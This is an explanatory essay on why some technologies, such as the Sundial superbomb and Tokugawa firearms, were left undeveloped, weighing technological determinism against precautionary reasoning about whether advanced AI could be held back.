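# Why some powerful technologies are left undeveloped, and whether the same restraint could apply to advanced AI

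## What it means to leave a technology undeveloped

Technological restraint means not developing or not using a technology, despite having the ability and some incentive to do so, because of its expected harms or wrongs. Governments have shown restraint, or appear to have shown it, with certain weapons, as have scientists and regulators with some kinds of medical research. Much of the recent interest in these cases comes from people who want to know whether similar restraint is possible with advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work.

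Sundial, a proposed hydrogen bomb that was never built, shows how hard such cases are to classify. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), about 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In July the physicist Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors, told the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two much larger designs: Gnomon, which would yield 1,000 megatons, and Sundial, which would use Gnomon as its trigger and yield 10,000. *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), equates Sundial's yield to some 670,000 Hiroshima bombs. A weapon of that size, exploded 28 miles up, could set fires over an area about as large as France, according to a 1963 study cited in *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein,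 2021).

The idea shocked the advisers. One objected that "it would contaminate the earth". Their chairman, I. I. Rabi, dismissed the talk as an "advertising stunt", but Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test did not take place, and Sundial was never built.

Moral revulsion explains only part of this. In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff asked for a study of bombs between 100 and 1,000 megatons. The Air Staff concluded that a 1,000-megaton bomb might be feasible but was undesirable, since lethal radioactivity might drift beyond the enemy's borders and the bomb might be impractical even to test. Very large bombs are also inefficient, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield. A bomb with ten times the energy reaches about 2.2 times as far and wrecks about 4.6 times the area, but weighs roughly ten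 times as much. Ten smaller bombs therefore destroy more, and they are easier to carry. Wellerstein concludes that the superpowers left the biggest bombs undeployed because they were harder to use and made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller weapons did not. The American stockpile of 1960 held some 20,000 megatons, twice the yield of Sundial.

### Capability, incentive and motive

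The definition of restraint contains three conditions, and a case has to meet all of them.

- *Capability.* The actor could have pursued the technology. This does not require a finished design, only a path that competent people at the time thought worth trying.
- *Incentive.* The actor stood to gain something by it: money, military advantage, prestige, lives saved.
- *Motive.* The actor held back because of a harm or a wrong. A counterfactual helps here. Take the harm away, leave the cost and the engineering as they were, and ask whether the work would have gone ahead. If it would have stopped anyway, the harm was at most a supporting reason.

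Teller's bomb, Sundial, meets the capability criterion fairly well, since Livermore was planning to test a version of the trigger. It meets the incentive criterion poorly. A scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory remarked in 1962 that no known targets justified even superbombs a hundredth of its size. The record on motive is mixed, so Sundial is a partial case at best.

Under the incentive condition, some decisions not to build dangerous AI don't count as restraint. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people build hardly any of the machines they could build, mostly because the machines would be worthless. She puts some AI in that class, since a machine that would probably destroy the world, including its makers, is worse than useless to them. Someone who was sure of this and declined to build it would be showing ordinary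 prudence. Restraint, as used here, requires that the people deciding expect to gain from the technology, or think they might, despite the danger.

Many technologies arrive late for reasons other than deliberate restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but people overlooked its potential as a drug. Grace recounts that nobody made a serious attempt to develop one until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, though it needed no new science. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme.

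### Sorting the doubtful cases

The last three examples come from *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog in which Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected cases of delay and restraint. Some of his other cases are harder to classify.

From 1946 to 1961 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered military aircraft, at a total cost of about $1.04 billion according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. By the end, engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but they had not built a prototype or flown any aeroplane on nuclear power. The auditors found that the programme's goals kept changing between open-ended research and a rush to produce a weapon, and that the Defense Department once took more than two years to make a major decision. President Kennedy called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and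 said a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars, Time reported in *Grounded by the Budget*.

Safety was also a factor. Idaho National Laboratory's account of the ground tests mentions "numerous safety concerns", and Maas blames risk as well as cost. It is also hard to say whether the program would have been cancelled without those concerns, because shielding people from the reactor was itself one of the engineering problems. But the reasons Kennedy gave were performance and money, so "abandonment" is the better word. It means ending work on a technology after development has begun, for whatever reason.

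Electric cars are easier to classify. Maas writes that they held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Weak batteries seem a likelier cause. Neither explanation involves anyone giving up electric cars for fear of what they might do, so the case doesn't count as restraint.

A committee ended OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network that Maas describes as an early internet. Committees cancel projects over money and control at least as readily as over danger, so without evidence that the members feared harm from the network, OGAS should be classed as a project stopped by bureaucracy.

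Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. Guns were a proven technology with an obvious use, so both capability and incentive were present. But the rulers imposed the limits on their subjects, and if the purpose was to keep weapons away from possible rebels, the harm they feared was to themselves. The case still satisfies the broad definition, though it looks much less like a sacrifice for the sake of others, and the restrictions depended on a government with the power to enforce them.

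### Research, development and use

People can decline to find out how something works, decline to build it, or decline to use it once it exists. Stopping one does not necessarily stop the others. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of recreational drugs. Decades of prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs but left production and use widespread. Sandberg's explanation is that the law can reach scientists more easily, because they mostly work in the open, in organisations that need funding and try to obey the law, whereas illegal drug makers are already criminals. Research is therefore often the easiest to stop, but stopping it does little about a product that people already know how to make.

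Soviet superbombs provide examples of the later stages. By the autumn of 1956 Soviet engineers had a bomb ready to test, with a planned yield of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. Officials could not predict how far the blast and fallout would travel, so they postponed the test. The project's sponsor died that December, and in 1958 the government decided to dismantle the weapon. This was a halt in development, caused partly by fear of harm.

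At the end of 1958 the two superpowers also began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to a defined kind of work, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The test moratorium lasted until 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing. Weapon designers had found the empty casing of the 1956 bomb in storage and built a new design to fit it, with a full strength of 100 megatons. They exploded it that October at half strength, which was still the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. After that, both sides limited what they deployed, and neither fielded bombs of that size. Wellerstein's account is a warning that an abandoned weapon can be revived quickly. The Soviet Union still had the casing and the people who knew how to fill it, and when the politics changed it needed only about four months to go from a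 proposal to a test.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

The best-known argument for stopping at the research stage is Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), which warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and was arguing against the direction of his own industry.

Joy's argument starts with the limits on earlier weapons. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He also thought the resulting machines or organisms might copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He rejected defensive shields because he thought their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat.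 Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who went. He concluded that the remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy to duplicate afterwards, so a country that developed them would be arming its future enemies. This is a good argument, but it rests on self-interest and concerned a military programme with no customers. Joy recognised that the new technologies were different, because companies were pursuing them for profit and because it is harder to check that others have given something up when the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Joy proposed inspection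 on an unprecedented scale, and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and be willing to blow the whistle. Some of Joy's forecasts have proved wrong. Joy thought a breakthrough to nanotechnological "assemblers", machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

Joy's worry about intelligent machines has held up better. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. People now discuss that prospect as either advanced AI, which as defined above includes the ability to do AI research, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task and is the usual target of proposed bans. At the end of 2026, publicly sold systems had not reached either level in all respects, but the gap had narrowed very quickly. AI agents, working alone or in large teams,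 regularly completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics. At the leading laboratories, AI was writing most of the code and doing a growing share of the research. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, remained imperfect.

### Counting what nobody built

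The more common restraint is, the more seriously a proposal like Joy's should be taken, particularly against the claim that useful technology is inevitable. Maas's essay drew on a longer list, which Maas said in online comments had about 160 candidate cases. The list was preliminary, and many entries needed much more investigation. The ratings of how strong the restraint was and how far each case carried over to AI were subjective.

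Maas argues that even a long list probably understates how many technologies have been left undeveloped. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but proposals that were never carried out get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Teller's bomb is an example. Most of his 1954 testimony is still classified, and when Wellerstein obtained a few of the Livermore reports on Gnomon through a freedom of information request in 2015, censors had blacked out nearly every word except the dates and numbers.

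Surviving records are also easy to misread. When a state turns down a promising technology, people later assume that it could never have worked, that the state knew this, and that the state would otherwise have pursued it quickly. They then mistake the refusal for an engineering failure. Maas accepts that some decisions rested on cost or doubts about feasibility, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Maas still claims that states held back more often than their interests would predict, and more often than people at the time expected.

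It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see restraint where there was none. A researcher looking for restraint will find many cancelled projects, nearly all of which had critics who called them dangerous, and can easily mistake a financial decision for a response to those critics. Even old and famous examples are uncertain. Writers on technology bans often cite the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on overseas trade, but Sandberg calls both "highly debatable" in content, length and effect. The evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban is thin, and the story may owe more to European ideas about a backward empire. Maas's example of electric cars looks like a milder case of the same error.

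AI Impacts tries to guard against this with a narrower category, the "resisted technological temptation". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines this as a case where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes technologies that simply failed and those an actor gave up for its own benefit. The American decision on biological weapons, as Joy explains it, would qualify only in part, because the United States expected to be safer without them. The stricter test leaves a short list. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers), a longer set of plausible cases that nobody at the group had examined, and a separate heading for technologies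 dropped for other reasons.

One error leaves real cases off the list and the other adds false ones, and the two do not cancel out. Nobody knows how large either error is, or how many tempting technologies there were in total, so a count of 160 candidates can't show how often such technologies are left undeveloped. Researchers can still test individual cases by looking at what people wrote before the decision and what they did when circumstances changed. Very large bombs do poorly on the second test, because in October 1961, with the Soviet superbomb in the news, a team at Livermore recommended that the United States reconsider weapons of 50 to 1,000 megatons for possible military use.

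## The argument that no useful technology can be held back

Technological determinism is the view that physical facts and competition determine which technologies people build, so deliberate choice changes little. If it is right, most of the technologies that people have declined to build were only delayed, and the rest were never much wanted. Academics have tended to use the label as an insult. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who wrote a thesis on the subject, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his department at Cornell had treated determinism as a straw man. The view now has open defenders, including the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

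### Bostrom's conjecture and its condition

The most general version of this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture". The entry of that name on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually acquire every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. An older version of the entry covered only "important basic capabilities", which is easier to believe because people won't bother to build every machine that physics permits.

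Bostrom's conjecture applies only if development efforts continue. If all research ended for good, through extinction or by agreement, the conjecture would still be true even though the technologies were never developed. It is less clear what the conjecture implies about a ban on one technology while other research continues. If "efforts" means science as a whole, it implies that the ban must eventually fail, but if "efforts" means work on the banned technology, it doesn't apply to a ban that holds, because that work has stopped.

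The conjecture also sets no time limit, so a ban that lasted two centuries would not be a counterexample. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) asks people who doubt that some technology will ever be developed whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale, and suggests they consider fifty years, two hundred years and ten thousand years.

Bostrom expects holdouts to fail because they face competition. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. But Bostrom describes a possible exception, a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could refuse a technology without being overtaken.

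### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe worked out the competitive mechanism in academic work published in 2015, before he became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models. He held that job when he restated the theory in the 80,000 Hours interview.

In this argument, any group is at first free to ignore a new technology. But every way of life needs resources to sustain itself and spread, and sooner or later one group uses the technology to become richer or stronger. The other groups then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe describes several layers of selection, with individual psychology and culture at the bottom and economic and military competition above them. The natural environment is at the top, because a society can beat all its neighbours and still ruin its land.

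Military competition can spread weapons even when fighting is rare, because governments copy a rival's weapons before losing a war to it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than learn from crashes. Dafoe thinks this is why scholars disagree about whether people choose their technology. Scholars who study particular decisions find people with ideas and interests and conclude that they do choose, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen.

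Some work in political science supports the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed technology adoption, because countries want to avoid attack or coercion. If so, the pressure should ease when competition does. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

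His main case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms. By his account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. The claim that Japan lost the technology is probably an exaggeration. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to open Japan to trade, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

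Japan's choice lasted more than two centuries, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. Japan was also refusing alone. Its case is good evidence that one country can't hold out indefinitely against better-armed outsiders, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if those outsiders refused too.

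### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take a much stronger position. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone now chooses. The three are the founders of Mechanize, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs there. Their argument has five premises:

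1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. People can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
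5. AI that replaces workers entirely offers such advantages, and AI that merely assists workers can't match it.

Some proponents of this argument conclude that someone will build AI that can do every job, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten its development or leave it to others.

The best-supported part of the argument is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that discoveries made only once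 needed explaining. For a recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Their example of convergence is the Spanish and the Aztecs, who had developed apart for over 10,000 years before they met in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. They illustrate the role of substitutes by contrasting nuclear power, which the United States could largely do without because it had coal and gas, with nuclear weapons, which have no equivalent and were built by many countries. They also cite controls that failed, such as the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

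### England's attempt to keep its machines

Another of their examples of a failed control is Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. Two of the three had already used it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), written while both were at the research group Epoch AI. England prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and the government repealed it. Drawing on the historian David Jeremy's work, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to slow the spread of its industrial technology in any meaningful way.

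The case shows how badly export controls work when foreign buyers are keen and the knowledge is in workers' heads. But it is weak evidence about restraint, because England was using the machines as fast as it could while trying to stop others from doing the same. Other countries had no reason to cooperate, and every foreign manufacturer works against a government that tries to keep a monopoly. If a government instead gives up a technology because it is dangerous, it has at least some chance of persuading foreigners to fear it too.

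A monopoly on a technology can last a long time. China kept silk-making from spreading to the West for centuries after the silk trade began, although controlling information was much easier then.

### Eventually and soon

The determinist case conflates four claims about useful technologies: that someone will build them eventually, that someone will build them soon, that they arrive in a fixed order, and that they take a fixed form. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

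Independent invention partly supports the claim that a useful technology will eventually be developed. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult was working on it too. A scientist who quits a field out of conscience should therefore expect to delay it by very little. But the example doesn't show what happens when a law, a loss of funding or a shared fear stops everyone at once, because nothing like that happened with aluminium.

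The evidence for "soon" is weaker. A list of simultaneous inventions includes only things that were invented, so it can't show how long each was possible before anyone tried. The flying shuttle was apparently possible for millennia before it was invented. Luke Drago gives more examples in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts.

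A determinist might say that wheels were not very useful there. Drago thinks this kind of reply makes the theory unfalsifiable, because whenever a technology comes late, the theory's defenders can decide that the technology offered no decisive advantage. This is a fair complaint about the essay's sweeping passages, but less so about its test of substitutes, which can be applied before anyone knows the outcome. Barnett and colleagues do acknowledge that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, which they explain by how long its benefits would take to arrive.

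A more careful claim about timing is that invention follows soon after a technology becomes cheap to develop. Dafoe points out that the basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computers were fast enough to make them very useful. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, someone is likely to find what works. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for image-recognition software, in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 or every 16 months. If those rates held for ten years, the same result would need about 180 to 10,000 times less computation, so a ban would have to cover far more people. But better software comes from research, so a ban that also covered research would slow this trend.

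The two sides are closer on timing than their rhetoric suggests. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, and they want to hire people to bring full automation sooner. Drago mocks this by comparing them to Marx, who wrote a pamphlet to bring about a revolution that he said was a law of history. Someone can consistently work to hasten what they believe is inevitable, but in doing so they accept that people can change when it happens. Whether a delay would be worthwhile is a separate question.

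### Order and form

Some technologies clearly have to come before others. It is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal power, for example. But many technologies do not depend on each other and could be developed in any order. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. Drago argues that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and cites solar and wind power, which governments and investors supported for years before they could compete with fossil fuels on cost. This approach, called *differential technological development*, brings forward safer or more protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangerous ones.

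Dafoe favours the idea but doubts that it is easy. Someone has to spot two feasible paths that others are not already pursuing, and anyone who could do that reliably could make a fortune. They also have to predict where each path leads. Even a success may achieve less than it appears to, because the market would have supplied the same thing a little later. For example, people worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Commercial chatbots turned out to need it, so Dafoe suggests that without those people it might have come perhaps two years later, which is quite a long time in AI.

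How fixed a technology's form looks depends largely on how loosely one describes it. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had "monumental stone architecture", but a cathedral looks very different from the Templo Mayor. Barnett and colleagues also cite the eye, since vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes. Drago replies that the number of eyes varies, with humans having two and spiders eight.

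For AI, the dispute about form is whether systems will replace workers or help them. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a robot that needs no person can be copied, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They think the same applies to nearly every job, and that firms that use AI to help workers will lose to firms that use it to replace them.

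Drago thinks that tools which keep people employed might win instead, because threatened workers would pay for them and many individual customers would help developers improve them quickly. He also favours powerful but narrow systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. He has a stake in this as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person. Part of his case was that AI agents in 2025 were still clumsy. They have since improved, which weakens that part of his case and makes the cleaning example look stronger. But the example concerns what firms would choose if the law let them, so it can't show that the law has to let them.

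### Does anyone have to want it?

Grace disputes the assumption behind all four claims, that economic forces are strong enough to override people's choices. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Different countries often became similarly cautious without any treaty. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic incentive as irresistible and see no value in a delay unless it is permanent.

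She calls the items on her list guesses, and most of them show delay or limited use rather than lasting refusal. Still, the Mechanize essay treats delay and limited use as barely worth having. If slowing technology for safety is as common as she thinks, a proposal to slow AI is fairly ordinary policy, and its critics need a more specific objection than that technology can't be stopped.

Grace's point that a world-destroying machine is worse than useless to its makers fits Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition spreads technologies that benefit the groups adopting them. If people can foresee the disaster, as engineers can foresee a crash from wind tunnel tests, they don't need to build the machine to learn that it would harm them. But this restrains developers only if the machine is likely to destroy them and they believe it is. Grace acknowledges that people might build such a machine by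 mistake, or because they value a chance at scientific success more than a share in the future. Developers may also be strongly tempted if they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and expect vast wealth otherwise, or if they expect a rival to go ahead regardless.

Selection also protects societies from a harmful technology only if some of them survive to learn from it. When a farming method ruins one society's soil, its neighbours can learn to avoid it, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI system that killed everyone.

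### Coordination can change too

Dafoe's mechanism works only when several groups compete and nobody can restrain them all. This has been true throughout recorded history, but these are political conditions, which can change. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to the Mechanize essay, arguing that humanity is not very coordinated at present but that the way it acts at large scales can develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people working to make human labour worthless.

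Bostrom's history gives this some support. He describes a long trend towards larger political units, from tribes to city states to nations and, more recently, bodies like the European Union. He also warns that a single world order might increase some risks while reducing others. But the trend towards larger units took thousands of years, and the builders of advanced AI are not planning to wait for it to continue.

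AI might help here. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, which reads people's views on a political question and drafts a statement they can agree on. Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, says its statements did better than those written by people hired for the same task. Getting rival governments to agree on what not to build is a harder problem, and Dafoe argues against assuming that more capable AI will solve such problems by itself.

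### The size of the gains

The best reply to Grace is that fracking and modified crops are poor guides to AI because much less was at stake. Erdil and Besiroglu note that few technologies, if any, have been able to raise economic output tenfold, so there is hardly any record of people regulating one. The closest comparisons they find are Neolithic farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Past restraint may not predict restraint with AI if the incentive to build it is far larger than any that people have resisted before.

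Their reason for expecting such gains is that AI would let an economy manufacture workers. At present, a country can reinvest its income in more machines but has to wait for people to grow up. If AI could do people's jobs, it could reinvest in both. In one simple model, which assumes no technical progress at all, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *c* is the cost of the hardware and electricity for one AI worker and *s* is the share of income that the economy saves. From 2023 chip prices and a middling estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put *c* at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its income, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country. With a brain estimate ten times higher, *c* would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything, so at those prices the result would fail.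 They expect falling hardware costs to help.

The lack of precedent also weakens the determinist argument. If vaccines and crops are too small to show whether people could hold back AI, then so are aluminium and the telephone. The main evidence left for determinism is England's sixty years of leaky export bans, but England was trying to keep a technology for itself rather than give it up. People also claim that AI is more dangerous than earlier inventions, and a developer's incentive to build it depends on the danger as well as the benefit.

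Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious in their paper than in the Mechanize essay they later helped to write. They give about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century. They expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, and they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they were asking whether regulation could hold growth to its historical pace for several decades, and they allow that it may well cause a delay.

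## When a possible catastrophe is a reason not to build

If people can at least delay a technology, they need some way to decide when its dangers justify doing so. The usual starting point is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if things go well and a loss *L* if they go badly, and *p* is the probability that they go badly. Building it then has a positive expected value when

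(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

If the loss is a thousand times as large as the benefit, building makes sense only when *p* is below about 1 in 1,000.

Insurers can use this method because they have records of thousands of fires and can make up for a bad year with good ones. There are no such records for a possible catastrophe. If expert estimates of *p* range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the expected loss in this example could be anywhere from a tiny fraction of the benefit to about nine times the benefit. A civilisation that loses everything also has no later years in which to recover. Comparing "build" with "never build" leaves out the value of waiting to learn more, because people who wait can still build next year, but may be unable to undo it once they have built.

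The size of the loss is contested too. If *L* includes everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, and the answer depends on numbers nobody can measure. *Democratising Risk* criticises this use of expected value in the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects). It also argues that defining such risks by the value lost ties the field to one group's values.

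### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a harm before scientists have proved it will happen. Governments adopted a weak form at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige anyone to act, and few people object to it.

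Strong forms of the precautionary principle oblige people to act. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are unproven, and put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. If applied strictly, this would ban a new technology until its developers had shown it to be safe. Official wording is often less clear. The philosophers Carter and Peterson quote a European Union description of the principle as "enabling rapid response in the face of a possible danger", and complain that it is too vague. It doesn't specify how likely the danger has to be or what the response should be.

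The most extreme version of the precautionary principle would forbid anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however small the chance. The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that the precautions themselves could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so the principle would forbid them too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who took strong precaution literally could therefore neither approve a technology nor ban it. A drug agency that demands more trials protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for the drug. Delaying any useful technology does similar harm, and some researchers have tried to calculate that harm for AI. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice vivid dangers and overlook the rest.

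This is a convincing argument against banning everything that carries a risk, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equally bad. Sunstein himself supports a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability.

### The least bad worst case

One way to choose without probabilities is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call "maximin". The rule is absurd in everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that anyone who followed it could never cross a street, since a car might hit them.

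In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when the rule is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth:

- The people deciding don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the estimates.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
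- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Crossing the street fails the first condition, because we know roughly how often cars hit pedestrians. Gardiner uses the fourth condition to exclude far-fetched fears like those in Manson's objection. But calling a threat realistic is already a rough judgment of its probability, which people can't make with confidence under the first condition.

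The second condition is the hardest to meet for valuable technologies. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about further gains, but someone dying of an incurable disease cares about them a great deal. The cautious option also needs to be safe. If holding back could lead to disaster, for example because an enemy builds the weapon first, every option has an unacceptable worst case and the rule may no longer favour restraint.

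Some philosophers doubt that precaution reduces to a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation systems to argue that several practices match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle, and that it makes little sense to rank them from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead bases precaution on an aversion to risk itself rather than to unknown probabilities. This approach can support giving worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. It seems more useful than strict maximin, because a risk-averse person can refuse a gamble even when the odds are known, and can still accept it if the possible gain is large enough.

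### Jonas on fear and the far future

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics mostly concerned people living near each other at the same time, but modern technology affects people in the distant future in ways we can't predict well. When the stakes are this high, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to forecasts of doom than to forecasts of bliss. He called this approach a "heuristics of fear", because imagining what we might lose helps us discover what we value.

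Jonas had two main reasons for treating good and bad forecasts differently. The first was that evolution works in many small steps, so life can survive the mistakes, whereas technology takes a few very large steps, which leave little time to correct errors. The second was that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity as a whole.

He did allow leaders to take extreme risks to prevent a supreme evil, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable. This exception is sensible but easy to abuse, since nearly every weapons programme has supporters who say it will prevent something worse.

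### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than care, and they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

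His main example is "easy nukes". Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A physicist who discovered this could ask colleagues to stop publishing, but would have to explain why, and that would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to work out why, and some would guess correctly. Foreign scientists would make the discovery independently. Confiscating glass and batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then far too many people would know how to make a bomb from whatever materials remained.

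The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

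- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

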